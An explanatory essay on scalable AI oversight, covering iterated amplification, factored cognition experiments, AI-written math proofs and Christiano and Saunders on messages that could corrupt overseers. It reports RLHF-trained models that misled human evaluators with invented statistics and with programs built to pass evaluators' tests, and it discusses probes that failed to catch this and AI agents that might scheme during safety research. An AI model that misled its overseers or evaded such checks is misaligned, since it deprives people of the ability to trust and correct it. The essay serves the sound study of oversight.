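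The two came closer to agreeing about track records. Christiano said that an overseer can't avoid sometimes approving an action because similar ones have turned out well, and that this brings back the same risk. Dai observed that people run this risk even without AI. For example, someone who tries security fixes until one silences the alarm may have broken the alarm instead of fixing the problem.

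Christiano's answer explains why developers wouldn't follow Dai's rule everywhere, but it is less persuasive for decisions that are few and dangerous. A company could insist on understanding every change to the software that controls a power grid and still accept an unexplained improvement to its ad placement. How much the company loses by insisting depends on how often nobody can understand the AI's best idea, which will probably happen more often as AI improves.

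### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Reviewers who prefer fluent answers can teach a model to be fluent instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a language model with a reward model.

In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more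 for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

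| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

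The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators who read the trained model's arguments did worse than chance.

Inattention doesn't explain this. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

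After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were harder to spot. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with invented statistics or carefully chosen fragments of the passage. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and the programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout made the error easy to find.

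Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

The study also tested a simple form of transparency called a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code on a certain cue, and a probe detected the flawed code almost perfectly. A similar probe did little or no better than chance on the model that had become misleading through RLHF.

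### The dispute over the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this study but ended up disputing it. Their paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR conference's blog, reports that the software cut off most of each passage before it reached the model during training. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage.

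A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Training can only make its argument sound more plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model gave one fixed answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%.

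This shows that the original training setup was a poor model of careful RLHF, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues kept their newer model and put the shortened passages back, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So something about the older model or its way of answering contributed to the original result, along with the missing text. They ran out of computing time before they could find out what. They also didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

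A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real people, who don't have time to check a long article. One reader objected that the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and never mentioned these choices.

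The critics had weaker objections for programming. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics said they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limitations accounted for most of the effect.

The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training produces misleading work, and it casts little doubt on the measurements of the evaluators. The evaluators had the passage, but in three minutes many of them still accepted wrong answers that came with a good argument. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

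On the other hand, the question task is a poor test of informed oversight. The AI in the plagiarism example knows that it copied, but here the model usually had no way of knowing the right answer, so it was closer to bluffing than to hiding something it knew. A model that knew the answer and had a reason to hide it might mislead people more effectively, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

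### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

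Judging work can be slow even in mathematics, which should be the best case for the hope that judging is easier than doing. A proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it, but authors skip steps that they expect an expert to fill in, and the expert may need weeks to do so. Major results typically take months or years to gain acceptance, as IBTimes Australia notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

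Part of the collection avoids this delay because OpenAI released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. Unlike a human reviewer's judgment, this check isn't affected by fatigue or persuasive wording. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

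A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem. Suppose a theorem is about prime numbers greater than 2, and the Lean version mistakenly assumes that the numbers are also even. No such numbers exist, so the software would accept a proof of any claim about them. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so the expert has far less to read.

Experts still have to check the other 58%, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of these results may contain errors. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean version. At two weeks of expert time each, checking them would take one person more than eight years. Many could be understood only by the few specialists in the relevant field, who have their own research to do.

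On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, repair proofs or clarify conditions. Fluent writing can hide a sign error because the text around it can still make sense. These first corrections are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since one day is enough time to check only a small part of the collection.

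The same shortage of experts affects training. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. The following month, OpenAI announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists graded its proofs, but people could not grade the millions of attempts a model might make in training.

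### Judgements that software can't take over

Mathematicians would still have judgements to make even if they had a complete set of Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or important, and it doesn't help people understand why the theorem is true. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, called the publication the start of a process and said that people would need time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) adds that the group did not endorse the proofs and asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

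Outside mathematics, software can do less of the checking. For a long report, it can check that quotations match their sources and figures add up. It can't easily show that the report omits nothing important, for much the same reason that the AI in the earlier example can't prove that a picture contains no message. An omission is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it, but nobody can list everything a report might have omitted.

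An overseer could score an AI on predictions that come true or fail within three months, and use its record to decide how far to trust its five-year plans. Dai and Christiano discussed this kind of track-record reasoning. It works only if the same skills and motives produce both the predictions and the plans. An AI might predict next quarter's sales very well and still recommend a strategy whose harms appear after the overseer has stopped checking.

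Overseers can't check arguments about values against a known correct answer. Software can calculate how many people a new hospital would serve, but not whether a town should build it instead of a school. A system trained to win approval for its recommendation could improve its score by finding better reasons or more persuasive ones, and an overseer who hasn't made up her mind may not be able to tell which.

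Safety research depends heavily on judgements of this kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do alignment research and people use the results to decide whether the next AI system is safe. To make that decision, people need to estimate the probability that the new system isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers). The paper calls this estimate an overall safety assessment and argues that it could be catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research.

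Some of the evidence behind an assessment would be easy to check, such as the results of a repeatable experiment. But someone also has to judge whether the experiments cover the ways the new system could fail, and whether results from today's AI will hold for a more capable one. Other AI systems can criticize the argument or argue the opposite case, but the developers still have to decide which arguments to believe. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty proof the next day, whereas a developer that wrongly judged a system safe might not get the chance to correct the mistake.

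## Building a stronger overseer by splitting up tasks

Someone who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. Suppose a city official has to choose between two designs for a transit system. She can't compare them at a glance, and it would take about ten years to see how either one performed. But she can make the choice easier by asking assistants narrower questions, such as what each design would cost, which neighbourhoods it would serve badly and how often it would break down.

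*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses a similar example to explain iterated amplification, a way of training AI on tasks that no person can judge alone. In this method, the assistants are copies of the AI in training. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarizes Christiano's proposal, uses the longer name, which people often shorten to IDA.

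### The training cycle

Each round of training has an amplification step and a distillation step. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question. In distillation, a new model learns to produce the person's final answer directly, without splitting the question. The new model then replaces the old one in the next round.

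At first the model answers at random, so the person answers easy questions by herself, and the model learns those answers. She can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the model learns those answers too. The model keeps improving as long as she and several copies of it together do better than one copy alone, even if only by a little.

The post compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search used the network to look further ahead and find better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those better moves without searching. The rules of Go determine who won, but iterated amplification has no outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines answers.

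To see how much time this saves, suppose she splits every question into three and spends 15 minutes on each, including the time to combine the answers. By the sixth round, each answer rests on the original question and five levels of sub-questions:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 judgements

| Round | Judgements behind each answer | Time if people made all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 minutes |
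| 2 | 4 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 13 | 3¼ hours |
| 4 | 40 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 121 | 30¼ hours |
| 6 | 364 | 91 hours |

If the model learned perfectly in the first five rounds, it supplies the three sub-answers almost at once, so the overseer needs only 15 minutes to produce an answer that would take a team of people 91 hours of work.

But training takes many such answers. If each round needed 10,000 of them, the overseer would spend 2,500 hours per round. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict how the overseer would split questions and combine answers, and used its predictions to produce the training data. She still has to supply new examples, because the sub-answers change as the main model improves.

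### Humans consulting HCH

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a person answers questions with access to a model M. Distillation trains M to imitate Amp(M). If M ever matched Amp(M) exactly, it would be a fixed point of the cycle, meaning that further rounds would not change it.

Christiano calls this fixed point HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build HCH, and Hubinger notes that training would reach it only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time.

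HCH is still useful for evaluating the method because it is the target of training. If a tree of people consulting one another would answer a question badly, training a model to imitate that tree more accurately won't help. Hubinger argues that the safety of HCH depends heavily on who the people are and how they answer. Since the tree contains only people, its designers can at least choose them and tell them how to work.

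### What the overseer still has to do

Amplification mainly lowers how competent the overseer needs to be. She doesn't need to master the whole subject, as long as she knows what to ask and how to weigh the answers. She also doesn't have to read everything. For example, if she is asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, she can split the question into questions about shorter and shorter passages.

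Distillation relaxes the requirement of speed, because the trained model answers without waiting for a person. It also reduces the time the overseer has to be present, although someone must return to teach the model when people's wishes change. (Some later versions would have AI take over the splitting as well.)

Splitting up tasks helps least with the overseer's attention. She may find it easier to concentrate on a 15-minute judgement than on a 91-hour project, but a model that imitates her when she is tired will learn her mistakes, which will carry over into later answers.

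The overseer also has to split questions well, which can be harder than it looks. Suppose an AI has to work out what its user would like it to do. An overseer might split this into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action best serves those values?" Both questions seem sensible, but answering them in turn produces an action optimized for an approximate description of the user's values, an outcome the feedback proposals were meant to avoid. A better split might include asking whether the user would want to be consulted first.

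Finally, she has to want to help. If she slants her answers to benefit herself, the model will learn to do the same, and no outside score will reveal it.

### When every judgement has to be right

Suppose each of the 364 judgements is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the final answer. The chance that the answer is right is then

0.99³⁶⁴ = 0.026

or under 3%. To raise it to 90%, each judgement would have to be right about 99.97% of the time, which allows one mistake in roughly 3,500.

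With real questions, a wrong sub-answer often matters less, because some sub-answers hardly affect the conclusion and the overseer may notice when one contradicts another. In the 2018 experiments, the process returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. But a larger tree of sub-questions has more places for undetected mistakes, so the method needs some way to correct them.

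Christiano proposed one in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. In its simplest form, three people (or models) answer each question and the majority wins. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 364 majority answers are right is then about 90%. People would need 273 hours instead of 91 to produce them. With five votes per question, the chance rises to 99.6% and the time to 455 hours.

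Simple voting requires a single correct answer that careful people will agree on, but many questions have several good answers. In Christiano's fuller version, three agents discuss the problem and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

Suppose 1% of the agents are bad. Then exactly one of the three is bad about 3% of the time. If the other two can't tell which proposal is bad, the system will pick it a third of the time, so the failure rate is still about 1%, the same as with a single agent. If they can always tell, the system fails only when two or more agents are bad, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The benefit of voting therefore depends on how well good agents recognize good proposals.

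Voting has to reduce errors by more than splitting increases them. Suppose that the overseer's own judgement and each of her three sub-answers are wrong with a small probability e. Splitting raises the chance of a wrong answer to about 4e. If three such answers go to a vote, the chance of a wrong majority is roughly

3 × (4e)² = 48e²

The error rate after a round is smaller than e if e is below about 2%, because voting then removes more errors than splitting adds. For example, a round lowers an error rate of 1% to about 0.5% but raises one of 3% to nearly 4%, and later rounds raise it further.

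Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the two steps could be balanced in this way. He also saw problems that the arithmetic leaves out. Agents carrying out a long plan can't vote on each action separately, because an action may make sense only as part of its proposer's plan. They would have to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue. A bad agent much smarter than the others could influence the discussion even if it never won a vote. And time spent criticizing proposals leaves less time to develop good ones.

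Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them has the same weakness as a vote among labellers who all consult the same chatbot.

### A program in place of the overseer

Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle in 2018 on five computing puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network and adding up all the values of a function that matched a pattern. A short program split the questions, so no human overseer took part.

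In one puzzle, the model had to work out where an item would end up after applying a rule for rearranging up to 64 items as many as 63 times. To find the item's position after 13 steps, the program queried the model for its position after six, queried it again for where that position would lead after another six, and then looked up the last step. The model could learn to answer questions about six steps from answers about three, and those from single steps, which the program could look up.

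The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer to every training question. The amplified version learned all five puzzles in somewhat more training steps, using about twice as much computing per question. But it needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the splitting program, depending on the puzzle, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

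A person could probably do such simple splitting in seconds. If each query took 15 minutes instead, 24,000 queries would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more queries.

Training stayed stable even though the model had to imitate a changing target without any outside score, which answers one serious doubt about the method. But the researchers said the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The program always knew a valid way to split the question, and it got the correct answer whenever it looked up a basic fact. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from real people.

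### People who see only one piece

The nonprofit Ought studied its central idea, factored cognition, with human participants. Ought (2018) described factored cognition as answering difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces for people who don't know the big picture. It built Mosaic, software in which participants answered questions by asking and answering nested sub-questions. In a December update, Ought (2018) described a second program, Relay, in which it dropped this structure to see how people would split tasks on their own.

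In July 2020, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans published a related experiment, "Solving Math Problems by Relay", which the forum LessWrong lists on its page about *Ought*. One participant later recalled a problem about prime numbers where an obvious intermediate step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. A newcomer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This is a good way to split a problem, but few problems have a piece that separates so cleanly.

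By October 2019 Ought had switched from splitting up the work itself to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work, an approach it called factored evaluation. More than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week between them on its experiments.

In the best documented of these experiments, Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was plausible. Ought hoped that an argument for a false claim would contain at least one implausible step.

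Ought (2020) reported that evaluations of the main claim alone did no better than chance. Evaluations that included one or two levels of supporting argument did better than this baseline across a range of settings. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and acknowledged methodological limitations, so the experiment supports only the conclusion that splitting up a task can help people detect some bad arguments.

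Checking more steps also produces more false alarms. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and participants catch a bad step 60% of the time but wrongly reject 5% of good steps. If one objection is enough to reject the argument, they will reject an argument with one bad step about 75% of the time, but they will also reject an argument with ten good steps about 40% of the time.

Film reviews were a practical choice because anyone can read the whole review and check the verdict. For the same reason, results from film reviews provide little evidence about subjects that take years to learn.

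### Summaries of books the labellers hadn't read

Three years after the computing puzzles, OpenAI tried task splitting with human feedback on a realistic problem. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

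A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized each section. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. If each stage shortens the text to an eighth, a book of 100,000 words becomes 12,500 words, then about 1,560, then about 195. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so it had some idea of what had already happened in the book.

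Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. Labellers needed to read only the text the model was summarizing, which was a section of the book at the lowest level and other summaries at higher levels. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much without splitting the task, because someone would have had to read the entire book.

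To test the model, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that it hadn't seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but human summaries were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and they missed important details.

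Full-book summaries scored significantly lower than the individual pieces of work, because errors from every level ended up in the final version. For example, when a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the main character's hand, the context shows that he is inviting her to dance. The model was given only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

The labeller at the next level couldn't have caught this. She would see a summary that mentioned a marriage proposal, and her instructions were to judge the next summary against that text, not against the book. She could follow them perfectly and still approve a false statement. One remedy is to keep the whole tree so that anyone can trace a claim back to the original passage, but this only helps if someone doubts the claim enough to check it.

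More training at the upper levels didn't help either. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 sections of each book and one summary combining them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last model trained on the whole tree was worse than an earlier one. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors from lower levels made the upper levels hard to learn, but they left a thorough investigation for later.

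The project is the strongest evidence that task splitting can help real people supervise long work. But its task was unusually easy to split, since a program can cut a book into pieces without understanding it. There is no similarly mechanical way to divide up a new medical treatment or a company's strategy.

### Uses documented in 2025 and 2026

There is little published evidence that anyone has used the whole cycle to supervise advanced AI. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented production use of amplification at a leading AI company. Companies split work among several AI agents to finish it faster, but this counts as amplification only if an overseer uses the pieces to judge or train a model.

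Ought moved on to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. It applied factored cognition in Elicit by designing it to carry out research in steps that people could supervise. This falls short of using task splitting to train a model more capable than its overseer.

Newer work has taken up the voting half of Christiano's plan. In one design for language-model agents, a model proposes an output and several independent copies check it. If too few approve, the model tries again. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a way to combine several models when more than half of them are good. The system can decline to answer when the models' outputs barely overlap, so it doesn't have to choose between proposals that nobody can compare. The speaker says he doesn't know how to get the good models in the first place,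 which is what iterated amplification was supposed to provide.

### Expertise that may not divide

The approach assumes that people can split hard problems into pieces small enough for someone with little time to solve. A critic asked Christiano whether a series of clever people, each working for one day, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about how sharply a curve bends. Each person would start the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening.

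The critic thought not, because someone who hasn't learned calculus can't recognize that the technique is needed, let alone judge a proposed version. The workers could pass notes according to rules, and the notes might eventually describe the invention, but no worker would understand it.

Christiano replied that experiments should settle the question, although developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a serious limit because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time.

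Christiano and colleagues gave further reasons in 2018 to think that splitting up tasks can work. The split can be inefficient, because the model still has something to learn from even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one. The finished model can learn its own way of solving the whole problem, so it doesn't have to work in pieces. And human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of a model wouldn't have.

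The comparison with organizations is weaker than it looks. A hospital's staff have trained for years and know a lot about one another's work, while people who each spend 15 minutes on a question have neither advantage. Modern language models supply some of the missing expertise. For example, they have already learned calculus from text, so an overseer can ask them about it. But this helps less with ideas that nobody has written down, and the overseer may be unable to check the model's explanation.

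Hubinger points out that amplification will also fail at any task that depends on flashes of intuition that a tree of people can't reproduce. In the book experiment, for example, resentment between two characters might build through dozens of details, each too small to include in a chapter summary. The final summary would then omit a major theme, even though no labeller made a mistake.

The assumption is also hard to disprove. Ought considered demanding tests, such as having people who haven't read a textbook solve its hardest exercise in short shifts. If they failed, a supporter could say that the exercise needed a much larger tree of subtasks than any team of people could provide, and that a trained model could supply one. That may be true, but if so, experiments with people can't settle whether the assumption holds.

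### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Even if people can split a task, the combination may do something none of them would want. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, though he understands no Chinese. Christiano's critic argued that, similarly, if thousands of kind people each follow a small part of a procedure and nobody sees the whole, their kindness would have no effect on what the procedure does.

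Christiano agreed that combining well-behaved agents doesn't guarantee a well-behaved system, but he argued that harmful behaviour has specific causes, mainly a search for whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't conduct harmful searches, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat the process.

The transit official could easily start a harmful search herself. Her assistants will give her information if she asks them to list the risks of each design, but if she asks them to generate a million proposals and return the one she would approve most readily, they may find one that exploits her blind spots, even though they all did what she asked. Christiano conceded that even well-meaning agents could set up such a search, and that amplification works only if people can become more capable without such searches. He saw this as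 a disagreement about how well thinking can be split up, and again hoped that simple experiments would resolve it.

Distillation adds another risk, because the new model only approximates the overseer and her assistants. Suppose the system has to write a program that solves Rubik's cubes. A program that also makes the computer's memory emit radio signals could solve the cubes just as well, so testing it on cubes wouldn't reveal the signals. A perfect imitation of a well-meaning person wouldn't write such a program, but an imperfect one might, even if it seemed human to everyone who talked to it.

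Christiano accepted that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He planned to have the amplified overseer inspect each new model and search for situations in which it would behave badly. She would need enough insight into the model's workings to solve the problem of informed oversight. She should have an advantage over the model because she has several copies of the previous model to help her. Christiano said he would largely give up on the plan if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible.

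Hubinger analysed a version of this in which the overseer inspects the model whenever its training target changes. She is then always at least as capable as the systems the model learned to imitate. But the model could become more capable than those systems if it found a more efficient way to do the same work. Hiding a flaw may also be easier than finding one. Her chances of finding a flaw would depend heavily on her tools for seeing inside the model.

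## How much information one overseer should see

In amplification, each overseer reads only one piece of a task, which saves her time. Christiano also wanted to keep the pieces small because he thought some messages might turn an overseer against the people she works for, and she would be less likely to see one if she read very little at once.

In this literature, "bandwidth" can mean either the number of decisions a person reviews in an hour (her review rate) or the amount of information she takes in for a single judgement (her input bandwidth). Christiano wanted to limit input bandwidth.

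### A day's reading or a few words

William Saunders pointed out in 2018 that Christiano's essays described two very different overseers. One, the high-bandwidth overseer, is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each task. She can read as much of the material as she has time for, look at everything her assistants send back, and take requests in ordinary language. Her main qualification is that she wants to help. The official choosing a transit system is a high-bandwidth overseer.

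A low-bandwidth overseer sees only items from a finite list, both in the question she receives and in her assistants' answers. Suppose she must find out which of two transit designs costs less. She receives the message "Is [x] cheaper than [y]?", where each letter stands for a document she can't open. She asks one assistant, a copy of herself, for the total cost in [x] and another copy for the total cost in [y]. They return two more messages she can't open, and she asks a third copy which of these contains the smaller number. No copy reads a whole design either, because each splits its own question in the same way. Christiano called this procedure meta-execution.

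Saunders had mostly pictured high-bandwidth overseers when he thought about amplification. He came to believe that Christiano's plan depended on low-bandwidth ones, and this made him more nervous about whether the plan would work.

### Messages that corrupt an overseer

Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. One example is a clever argument that persuades an overseer to sabotage the group's work. Blackmail might have the same effect.

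Majority voting doesn't protect against an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy of a person will probably persuade all the others who read it.

An attack could also spread, because a corrupted overseer can write an answer that corrupts whoever reads it. If each of the 364 judgements in the tree from the sixth round of amplification independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the overseer to an attack, the chance that at least one overseer meets an attack is about 30%. An overseer further up might notice an ordinary mistake, but an attack that reproduces itself in every answer would reach the top in five steps.

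Security amplification is the problem of combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano's approach starts with a measure of how complex a question is. Imagine someone who picks questions at random, using any method that isn't deliberately harmful, and let p be the chance that she picks a particular question. Its complexity is

k = −log₂ p

A question that an overseer would pick one time in a thousand has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one she would pick one time in a million has about 20. Christiano hoped that overseers could split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest message that could corrupt one of them. No individual overseer would then see such a message, and an attacker would need a more complex one to corrupt the group. Building a group out of such groups would force the attacker to use a still more complex message.

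A subquestion isn't always simpler than the question it came from. Suppose the random picker spends half her time choosing a question and then picking one of the 16 subquestions it leads to. Each question then contributes 1/32 of its probability to each of its subquestions. "When did this event happen?" can come from many questions, such as whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it followed from the Spanish flu. If 100 equally likely questions lead to it, it is at least 100/32, or about three, times as probable as any one of them, so it is simpler. If only ten do, the calculation gives a minimum of 10/32, which doesn't show that it is simpler.

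In general, the calculation works if anyone who saw the subquestion would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. Christiano presented this as a sketch and said his definition of complexity couldn't be the right one.

Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses that the AI inherited from people, and training can introduce others. The overseer would still need informed oversight to protect her from the model she is training.

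### From 27 bits to 100 bits

Christiano guessed how many random questions a careful overseer, such as an AI researcher briefed on the known dangers, would see before one of them was an attack. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

Saunders treated these figures as sizes for the list of inputs an overseer may see. The two readings are related. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so if every question on the list has a probability of at least one in 10⁸, the list can't contain more than 10⁸ questions. But a list of that size could still be unsafe, since someone could fill it with unusual and dangerous questions.

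Picking one item from a list of n takes log₂ n bits of information, or about 27 bits for 10⁸ items and 100 bits for 10³⁰. The table compares Saunders's everyday equivalents with what those amounts of information allow.

| Kind of input | Bits per item | Saunders's range | Range calculated from the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6.6 to 24.9 |
| Words from a list of 10,000, in any order | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7.5 |
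| Lowercase letters, in any order | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5.7 to 21.2 |
| Words of typical English | about 5 | 10 to 38 | about 5 to 20 |

The first three rows agree, apart from rounding. The last row doesn't, because Saunders's range implies only about 2.6 bits per word. A common estimate for English is about one bit per letter, or roughly five bits per word, which halves the number of words. On that estimate, the limit Christiano considered safe is under 14 words.

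The advantage of the lower figure is that people could test it. Christiano calculated that one person producing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce two million. He thought people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. At a factor of 50, ten people could do the equivalent of 100 million random questions in a year. Even at a factor of 1,000, they would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰.

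Finding no attack in 10⁸ random questions would still leave some doubt, because an attack with a probability of one in 10⁸ has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. Christiano said he would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he expected that people could strengthen the overseer against any attack it did find.

### A lookup table in place of the overseer

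If an overseer can receive only a finite number of inputs, a lookup table of her responses could replace her. Recording 10⁸ responses at 30 seconds each would take about 830,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 400 people. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task, however many times the system consulted it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

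Part of amplification's appeal was that an AI would learn from people how to reason, and would pick up their common sense and their ways of noticing that something is wrong. With low-bandwidth overseers, the AI instead learns a reasoning procedure that people have to work out explicitly. Wei Dai had pointed out that such a system wouldn't end up reasoning like a human.

When each overseer sees only a few words, much of the competence has to come from whoever designs the procedure. Saunders imagined a safety team writing a manual for the people who answer the questions. Each person would act as a compressed lookup table, replacing a list of answers too long to write out. It is easier, for example, to train a translator than to write down a translation of every possible ten-word sentence. Unlike a table, a person can also recognize a typing error and answer the intended question, but someone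 who sees so little has few chances to notice anything unusual.

One reader objected that this brings back the need for researchers to find and solve every important problem of reasoning before they build the system. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that the team could add redundancy, for example by including misspelled versions of each question and a thousand sanity checks.

The objection is serious for continual feedback, which was supposed to spare designers from settling everything in advance. The table wouldn't have to contain anyone's preferences, so the system could keep collecting new information about what people want, but its way of interpreting that information would be much harder to revise. Christiano hoped to find a small "core" of reasoning steps that could produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought if a system used them enough times. He expected this core to contain a method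 by which people would reach answers to philosophical questions, not the answers themselves.

### Settling a dispute with one pixel

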